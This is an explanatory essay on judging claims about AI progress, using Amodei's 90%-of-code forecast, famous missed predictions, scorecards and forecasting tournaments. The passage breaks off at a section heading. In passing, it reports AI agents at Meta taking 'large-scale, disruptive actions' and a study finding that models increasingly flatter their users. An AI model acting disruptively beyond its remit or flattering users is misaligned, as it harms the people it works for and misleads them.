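# How to judge whether claims about AI progress have come true, and which milestones would settle them

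## What a claim about AI progress says, and when it counts as settled

Claims about AI progress are statements that computer systems can now do some kind of work, or will be able to do it by some date. Companies make them when they launch a product or sell shares, researchers when they publish a result, and users when a tool surprises them. They became far more common after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Most claims since then have been about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text, including computer code, by training on enormous amounts of it.

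Governments, employers and investors act on claims about AI progress, so it matters which ones are true. People who follow the field closely often disagree about that, even years after a prediction's deadline, and quite often they agree on the facts but disagree about whether the prediction came true. This is usually because the claim was a short sentence that left something out, and each side has filled it in differently.

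### The parts of a claim

The claim "AI can write software" is too vague to check. To check it, we would need to know which system it refers to (a product on sale or a model still in the laboratory) and which task, since a ten-line script and a bank's payment system are both software. We would also need to know how often the system must succeed, how much time and money it gets, and whether a person may help. The claim needs a comparison, because beating a beginner is a different achievement from beating an expert. It also needs someone to judge the result and, if it concerns the future, a date.

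*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its language model Claude to develop further models, includes a result with nearly all of those details filled in. With every release, staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026, a version named Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The report gives the system, task, conditions, comparison and date, and the result can be judged mostly by measuring running time. The claim is narrow because it is so precise, and Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

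### From capability to economic effect

A fully specified claim can still mislead, because the same words can describe four different facts. *When AI builds itself* contains evidence on each.

A capability is something a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions, so a single success proves it. For example, when a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours, Claude isolated the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken people two to three days.

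Reliability is how often a system succeeds when people use it repeatedly under ordinary conditions, so a single attempt cannot establish it. On the most open-ended work that Anthropic's staff gave Claude, 76% of sessions succeeded in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. Even at that rate, which is high for hard problems, a project with five such steps that all had to work would succeed without correction only about one time in four, if failures are independent (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25).

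A system is useful if people get more or better work done with it than without it, after counting the time spent checking and correcting its output. A tool that drafts an hour's work in five minutes saves no time if the draft takes an hour to check. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate such gains. Randomised trials, which decide by chance who works with the tool, can check such estimates.

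An economic effect is a change in final outcomes such as finished products, prices and jobs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has become a bottleneck there, so some of the time saved writing code is lost waiting for review.

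Success at one level makes success at the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people who grade predictions can confuse the levels without noticing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a web page that marks public predictions as hits or misses, lists this one as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton's advice about training was clearly bad, and the headcount is fair evidence of that. But his forecast was about capability, and a headcount can't establish whether software read scans better than radiologists did in 2021, since a profession can grow for reasons unrelated to how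 good the software is.

### Resolution criteria, proxies and the clairvoyance test

To keep a claim's meaning from shifting, forecasters write a resolution criterion before the outcome is known. It specifies what observation would make the claim true or false, and who decides. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls a question about the future a "proto-question" if its general thrust is clear but it is too imprecise to resolve objectively. Most public claims about AI are this imprecise.

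Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, uses the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future, but doesn't know what the questioner had in mind, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI be brilliant at mathematics by 2025?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as brilliant. The Ledger's rule for a similar prediction passes, or comes very close. It requires an AI built before the contest to reach the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions at an International Mathematical Olympiad no later than 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, exactly the cutoff, which left little room to dispute whether the prediction had come true.

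The drawback of an exact rule is often that it measures what people can count, which is rarely what they care about. An olympiad score, for example, is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for general mathematical ability. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the ability it stands for. But a score can rise without a matching improvement in ability, and companies that advertise the score have a reason to raise it either way.

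Unlike the clairvoyant, real judges depend on published data, so a question with a clear meaning can still go unanswered. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had produced with AI and found three with no valid answer, all because a source was missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted the data collection. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write and edit questions with some care, about 8% of questions have been annulled. Written criteria also leave room for judgement. When Bosse and colleagues had three AI judges resolve 1,499 questions with written criteria, the judges failed to agree on 131.

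A workable standard is to call a well-worded claim "unambiguously true" when the people who doubted it and the people who made it reach the same verdict from the same evidence, and that verdict survives later checks. Agreement from doubters matters more than agreement from supporters because doubters usually concede only when they can no longer explain the evidence away. Not every doubter has to agree, since some people will never concede anything, but those who gave reasons beforehand and have since looked at the evidence should. Later checks are needed because everybody may have agreed too early, for instance if a test question had leaked into a model's training data. Repeating a claim doesn't add evidence for it, so fifty articles that trace back to one interview count as one piece of evidence.

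### Ninety per cent of the code

A prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows how much a few missing words can matter. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he is asked on 10 March about AI and jobs. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He also said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

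Unlike most predictions, this one has both a number and a date. Its window ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025. But it has no judge, and the clairvoyant would have to ask whose code counts, how to count it, and whether a passage is "written by AI" if a person rewrote half of it before accepting it.

Within days, journalists were reading the prediction as covering all code. Fortune (2025) reported on 13 March that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. This broad reading is natural, since the conversation was about employment across the economy. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the prediction's deadline as six to nine months and judged it largely true of Anthropic itself.

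Amodei had also adopted the narrower reading by then. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles repeated the first statement.

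The exchange is in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The post remains the most careful attempt to settle the matter. Redwood Research accepted the narrow reading of Amodei's claim and set a rule for which code to count. The rule would include code that Anthropic's employees write or might plausibly have written, probably measured by commits to the company's repositories. It would exclude code that models produce during their own training, and probably also scripts that are run once and thrown away. By that count, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of Anthropic's code, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If all useful code was counted, including throwaway scripts, it estimated that the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

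The gap between those ways of counting persisted as the models improved. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged lines in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. It explained in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also covered scripts and experimental code. It added that the 80% figure is conservative, because the company cannot attribute every line and because other software automatically generated some of the remainder. News coverage of the document gave different figures in headlines that were both accurate, with "over 90" per cent in The Decoder and *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in The Next Web.

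Anthropic used a third unit, the code contribution, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give a figure for how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic repeated the 90% figure in an amended filing on 2 November, which Europa Press covered in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), with a headline that refers to "the code" and leaves out "contributions".

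| What one counts at Anthropic | Claude's share in autumn 2025 | Claude's share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into the shared code | About 50% (Redwood Research) | More than 80% in May (Anthropic) |
| All useful code, scripts included | Closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | 90% or more, by the leaders' estimate (Anthropic) |
| "Contributions", undefined | No figure | More than 90% in September (Montoro) |

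The AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction under 2025 as "AI writes 90% of code", with no company in the title, and grades it as missed. That grade is hard to fault for a claim about all code. Anthropic makes the tool and is among its heaviest users, so if AI wrote only about half of Anthropic's merged code a month after the deadline, it cannot have been writing 90% of the code elsewhere. The prediction also missed its deadline if it covered only Anthropic's code, unless throwaway scripts count, and Redwood Research thought few listeners would include them.

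The statement in the filing is also true, and it does not contradict the Ledger's verdict. It concerns one company rather than the world, contributions rather than "the code", and a month a full year after the last day of Amodei's window. Because of these three differences, the filing does not show that Amodei was right. The Ledger's verdict is about 2025, so it does not show that AI wrote less than most of the code at a leading laboratory in 2026.

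Amodei's forecast missed, but Redwood Research read it as giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and forecasts made with that confidence should fail about a third of the time. In October 2025, Redwood expected the 90% mark to be reached 9 to 15 months after the prediction. By month fourteen, the AI-written share of merged lines was somewhere above 80%, so even Redwood's later timetable looks about right or slightly too fast. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction true when, on the ordinary reading, it was not.

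People also disagree about whether the share of code was worth predicting. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one participant calls the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, since anybody can write a script that generates thousands of them. Another replies that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, and probably what Amodei had in mind. Counting lines is a fair way to grade the forecast as worded, but a poor proxy for how much faster the work goes, which is what most people wanted to learn from it. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week writing code and the rest on design, testing, review and meetings. If AI took over 90% of the writing without taking up any of the engineer's time, it would free 30% of the week, and the engineer would get through about 1.4 times as much work. Redwood Research guessed that the gain at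 a 90% share would be less than twofold. The staff whom Anthropic polled five months later, when newer models were in use, estimated their own gain at fourfold.

Code volume is no better a guide. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the filing, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply between the two quarters, a few engineers with very high output may have pulled the average far above the typical level, or the company may count more code as "contributed" than as "merged". The two figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

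Amodei could have predicted that Claude would be the recorded author of at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code between 10 August and 10 September 2025, excluding files generated by other software, and named an outsider to do the count. The clairvoyant would have accepted that prediction, but it would almost certainly have turned out false. In 2025, Redwood Research asked for an official figure and an exact account of how Anthropic had measured it and what it included. Anthropic has now put an official figure in a securities filing, where a false statement can bring legal liability. But it has not defined what counts as a contribution, so even a doubter who accepts the figure cannot tell whether Claude's share of merged lines has passed 90%.

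## The case for distrust: promises that missed their dates

Amodei's forecast about code was one of many that missed their dates, and a good number of people who follow the industry now give such forecasts almost no weight. They argue that most of the people who announce progress in AI run or have invested in the companies that sell it, so they gain customers, staff and investment when the public believes them. A failed forecast does them little harm, because by then they have raised the money and the press is covering other stories. They can then repeat the forecast with a later date. An announcement gives us little reason to believe it if the person making it would have done so whether or not it was true.

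There is reason to distrust these announcements even if everyone making them is sincere. Investors tend to back people who expect their technology to work soon, so optimists make most of the announcements.

Predictions by Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, are a clear example of a moving date. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and if not, then "next year for sure". Both statements are in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection in which Taylor grades forecasts that have come due. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* explains that "a few years" is a convenient interval because it is near enough to excite people but distant enough that most will have forgotten the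 promise when it comes due.

Incentives can also change what the same people predict. In May 2026, Fortune's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* linked the two men's softer tone on unemployment to the share sales that their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were preparing. By August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now pretty sure AI is net job creating*, Altman had written of AI's effect on jobs so far, "This is not what I expected." He may simply have looked at the employment figures, and the timing is suggestive but weak evidence of a motive. A sceptic can say that the old warnings advertised a powerful product and that the new reassurance is meant to make the companies look like safe investments, but an explanation that fits both statements can't show that either was insincere.

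### Radiologists, hallucinations and agents

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which he called "completely obvious", is the oldest of the famous misses. The AI Forecast Ledger cites the growth in the number of radiologists and a 2025 article that describes a significant shortage of them. In August 2026, the Ledger's daily news page, *The Wire* (2026), summarised a magazine article which found that AI had transformed the radiologist's job without eliminating it.

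Hinton doesn't fit the argument from incentives well, because he was a scientist talking about methods he had helped to invent and wasn't selling software to hospitals. He seems to have been wrong because he knew much more about image recognition than about what radiologists do all day.

The second promise concerned hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up and presents as confidently as true ones. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of the chatbot company Inflection, predicted that they would be largely eliminated by 2025. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, says that LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman didn't take the bet.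 This is Marcus's own account, and people turn down bets for many reasons, but it is what the sceptics' argument would lead us to expect when being wrong would cost money. In April 2024 a former Google researcher predicted in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) that the problem could be solved within another year.

Contrary views were common at the time. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, reported doubts that hallucination could be fixed at all. A month later, in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), Marcus predicted that OpenAI's future models, GPT-5 and GPT-6, would still hallucinate if they were just bigger versions trained on more data.

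The errors continued in 2025, the year Suleyman had named. Early that year, Google had to correct a Super Bowl advertisement in which its Gemini model misstated Gouda's share of the world cheese market, though Google attributed the error to incorrect information on the web rather than a hallucination. In June, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that embarrassing errors were still holding back adoption and that AI companies were putting speed and scale ahead of fixing them.

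The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court ordered lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases to pay more than $110,000. But the number of such cases rises as more lawyers use chatbots, even if each chatbot makes fewer mistakes. On a test of factual questions by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated 4.2% of the time. This was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right, a condition that matters because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Suleyman set no threshold for "largely eliminated", so nobody can say whether 4.2% would have qualified, but the result came at least ten months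 after his deadline either way.

Sam Altman wrote on 6 January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" before the end of the year and have a real effect on what companies produce (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025). Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

A year later Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judged that this hadn't happened. Agents had become good at programming, but no equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, spoke of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and thought "the Decade of the Agent" a better description. The sellers' behaviour also supports Newport's judgment. Marc Benioff of Salesforce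 had announced a "digital labor revolution" early in 2025. *Salesforce revamps Agentforce to try to pull customers across the gap* (Kahn, 2025) reported that by October his company was releasing features to get customers to adopt agents faster than they had over the past year.

The Ledger grades Altman's forecast as missed, and most listeners would agree. The forecast's literal wording makes that verdict less secure. A sentence with "may" in it is almost impossible to falsify, and the "first" agents need only have changed output at a few software companies, which is close to what Newport concedes about coding. Even someone who thinks the forecast was partly right can fairly complain that this kind of hedging lets a forecaster take credit if the thing happens and have an excuse if it doesn't.

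Newport also concluded that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees. That conclusion has held up less well than the verdict on 2025, because Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code by the autumn of 2026. Outside programming, the record was still mixed in August 2026. The Ledger's news page carried a report on Meta's abandoned plan to reorganise around agents. The plan would have cut some teams by 60%, and agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions" while it was under way. Three days earlier, the page had carried a Stanford study in which employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 19% relative to more resistant occupations.

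### What the scorecards count

Anecdotes like these prove little by themselves, because anybody can find three failed predictions about anything. Several people have therefore tried to keep systematic records. In February 2026 a software engineer who writes on the site nethuml published a timeline of claims about AI. A timeline can show how often people have made the same promise, but to measure how often such promises fail, we need records that also include the ones that came true and give a verdict on each.

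The AI Forecast Ledger gives each prediction a grading rule, dated quotations with archived copies, and a log of every change of verdict. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, also check the result blind. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, keeps the longest-running record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also tracks forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives made around 2017.

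Two further records are useful for comparison because the forecasters grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus, a sceptic, counts how many of his high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct.

| Record | Whose forecasts | Due and graded | Came true |
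|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger (August 2026) | Prominent people's | 5 | 1 |
| Brooks, self-driving cars | Industry executives' | 18 | 0 |
| Taylor, forecasts about 2025 | Prominent and online commentators', and Taylor's own | 12 | 1, and 1 in part |
| State of AI Report | Its authors' own | 69 | 33, and 13 in part |
| Marcus, forecasts about 2025 | His own | 17 | 16 |

The success rates run from zero to 94%, and much of the difference comes from who chose the forecasts. The Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and a prediction usually gets attention by being extreme. Taylor admits a similar selection effect, since people who expect AI to impress are more likely to make notable forecasts about the near future. The only forecast on Taylor's list graded simply correct was one by Marcus, that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the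 end of 2025. Taylor's own forecast failed because it underestimated the models.

The Ledger's sample is also tiny. Seven of its 12 forecasts are still open, and one more success would raise its hit rate from 20% to 33%. Even if the five settled forecasts were a random sample, which they aren't, one success in five would be statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 72% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Even so, three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies (Altman, Amodei and Musk). The one hit, an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI will kill everyone and had no product to promote.

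Careful grading doesn't help if the rule is wrong. Hinton's forecast was about capability, but the Ledger grades it by headcount. The Ledger's log dates that entry to June 2026, five years after the deadline, so whoever wrote the rule could already see the outcome. The two AI models can check whether the evidence satisfies the rule, but not whether the rule matches what the forecaster said.

Brooks did at least commit himself in advance, and he hasn't changed the wording of his original predictions. He marks an event as NET ("no earlier than" a year), BY (by a year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050), and when the date arrives he colour-codes the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them too pessimistic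 in 2018. In the middle of 2026 he judged seven more before their dates, six in his own favour and one against him, which left 19 open. The method somewhat favours pessimists, because a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, and most inventions don't arrive in any given year.

Waymo, Google's sister company, is an awkward case for Brooks because it runs taxis without a driver. He had predicted that a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it, because remote staff still step in when a car gets stuck, and he has a grading category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what was promised but fall short of it. His objection is reasonable, since the executives had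 promised cars that needed no human help, and paying people to help makes the business less profitable. But sceptics and companies can both avoid admitting that a forecast failed by choosing a definition that suits them, and Brooks's is strict. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he better handles another forecast, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, and still expects to be right because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027.

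### Late or never

In all these records, a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true. That is the correct way to grade a forecaster who named a date, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know what AI will be able to do. A missed date is evidence about the speed of progress and only weak evidence about whether the predicted ability is possible. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of the code missed its window, then came within reach at his own company the following year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that company leaders had been late more than wrong.

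Hallucinations show how drawing the stronger conclusion could mislead a reader. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, describes a Stanford University study that tracked weaknesses of language models documented in earlier papers. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the paper that first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Anyone who decided in 2025 that models would always make up their sources was about as wrong as Suleyman. But about half of the weaknesses remained, and three had become worse, including the models' habit of flattering their users.

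How much lateness matters depends on the decision. A company that dismisses its support staff because it expects agents to arrive this year is in trouble if the agents take two years. A medical student choosing a speciality for a forty-year career should care far less about whether Hinton's prediction was five or fifteen years late than about whether it eventually came true.

### How far one more promise should move a reader

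The argument from incentives supports ignoring an announcement rather than disbelieving it. If companies would make a promise equally often whether it was true or false, hearing it should not change what a reader believes. More realistically, companies are somewhat more likely to promise things that will happen, because they can see their own unreleased models and don't want to look foolish. A promise should then make the reader slightly more confident that it will come true.

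Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives claims of some kind a 20% chance of being true, and that a company makes a promise for 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, so a promise is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false, so the company makes promises for 12 true claims and 32 false ones. A claim that comes with a promise therefore has a 12 in 44 chance of being true, or about 27%. Odds give the same answer more quickly, since 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.

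Repeated promises add little evidence when the people making them share investors, hopes and reasons to sound confident. Five independent promises of this strength would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 65%, but promises from such people are far from independent, and the fifth may add nothing. If the reader's 20% came from a list of past promises, as the Ledger's hit rate does, it already describes promised claims, and raising it on hearing the promise would count the promise twice.

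To shift their estimate further, the reader needs evidence that is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Outsiders could provide it by testing the system on tasks the company hasn't seen and committing to publish the result either way. If a system with the claimed ability would pass 80% of the time, and a system without it 4% of the time, a pass is 20 times as likely when the claim is true. A pass would raise the same reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to about 83%.

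Evidence can also be strong because of who supplies it. A critic who concedes that a system works, or a customer who renews after a year of using it, would be unlikely to do so if it didn't work. A company is also unlikely to reveal something it would rather hide unless it is true. Salesforce had good reason to describe its customers as eager, so its efforts in October 2025 to speed up their adoption of agents are better evidence about agents that year than Benioff's talk of a revolution.

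## The case that forecasters were too cautious: scored predictions since 2022

Researchers can avoid the selection effects in lists of famous promises by asking a group of people the same questions in advance and comparing every answer with what happens. Several teams have done this for AI since 2022. On most of the questions whose outcomes are now known, the typical forecaster expected less progress than occurred, and people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects were among the most cautious.

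Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues from results like these that the usual complaint about hype is backwards. On this view, the few executives with products to sell who predicted advances too early are a distraction from the hundreds of other people, most with nothing to sell, who expected too little progress. A government that had planned around the typical forecast would have been surprised by how soon the advances came.

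### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Participants in a 2022 tournament estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by July 2025, when it did happen, and experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that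 a 50% forecast would have scored. If no AI had won gold by then, they would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007, which are both excellent.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If an event has a chance q of happening and the forecaster says p, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The second term depends only on the question and is largest when q is near 50%, so raw scores aren't comparable between people who answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a version of the score that corrects for each question's difficulty.

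A dispute over Metaculus shows why the baseline matters. A critic called the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI "near chance", and Metaculus objected that a Brier score of 0.207 is nothing like a coin flip. That is technically true, but someone who knew only that 29% of a set of questions would resolve "yes" could score about 0.206 by answering 29% to every one. Metaculus's better argument was that its forecasters had clearly outperformed naive baselines.

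The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. To find out whether forecasters were too cautious, we have to compare the outcomes with their median forecast, the one in the middle when all the answers are put in order. If a group isn't biased in either direction, the outcome should be higher than its median on about half the questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 superforecasters and experts who took part had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had an answer, and the institute published the accuracy results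 that September.

On AI, the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
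| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise is weak evidence of misjudgment, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. They aren't independent, because an improvement in language models tends to raise all the scores together. At the other extreme, if an AI good enough to win the gold medal was certain to reach the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, about 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The superforecasters therefore almost certainly misjudged AI. The experts seem to have erred in the same direction, though it is possible, if unlikely, that they were just unlucky.

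The same forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The superforecasters' greater scepticism made them more accurate than the experts on both questions, but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

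Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so the result doesn't show how well a trend line would have predicted AI.

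### The AI Digest survey

The tournament's participants answered before most people had used a chatbot. Two years later, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed a very different group for forecasts about 2025, recruiting 421 people mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in the field, though most of these had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

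Survey respondents estimated the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so some benchmarks have two starting scores.

| Benchmark | Score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
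| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld and much too low on Cybench, where some had ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-benchVerified, where some had reasoned that companies were training specifically for the test and others that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

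The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey, which used old data for OpenAI and so gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even so, many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

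The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public.

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risks in four categories. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI decided the answers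 by rating itself. But the miss on weapons is informative, because the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her answers had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Sceptics usually warn of the opposite pattern, in which impressive test scores lead to little practical use. A year of fast-growing sales doesn't prove that customers get their money's worth, but it is hard to explain by hype about benchmarks alone.

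### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

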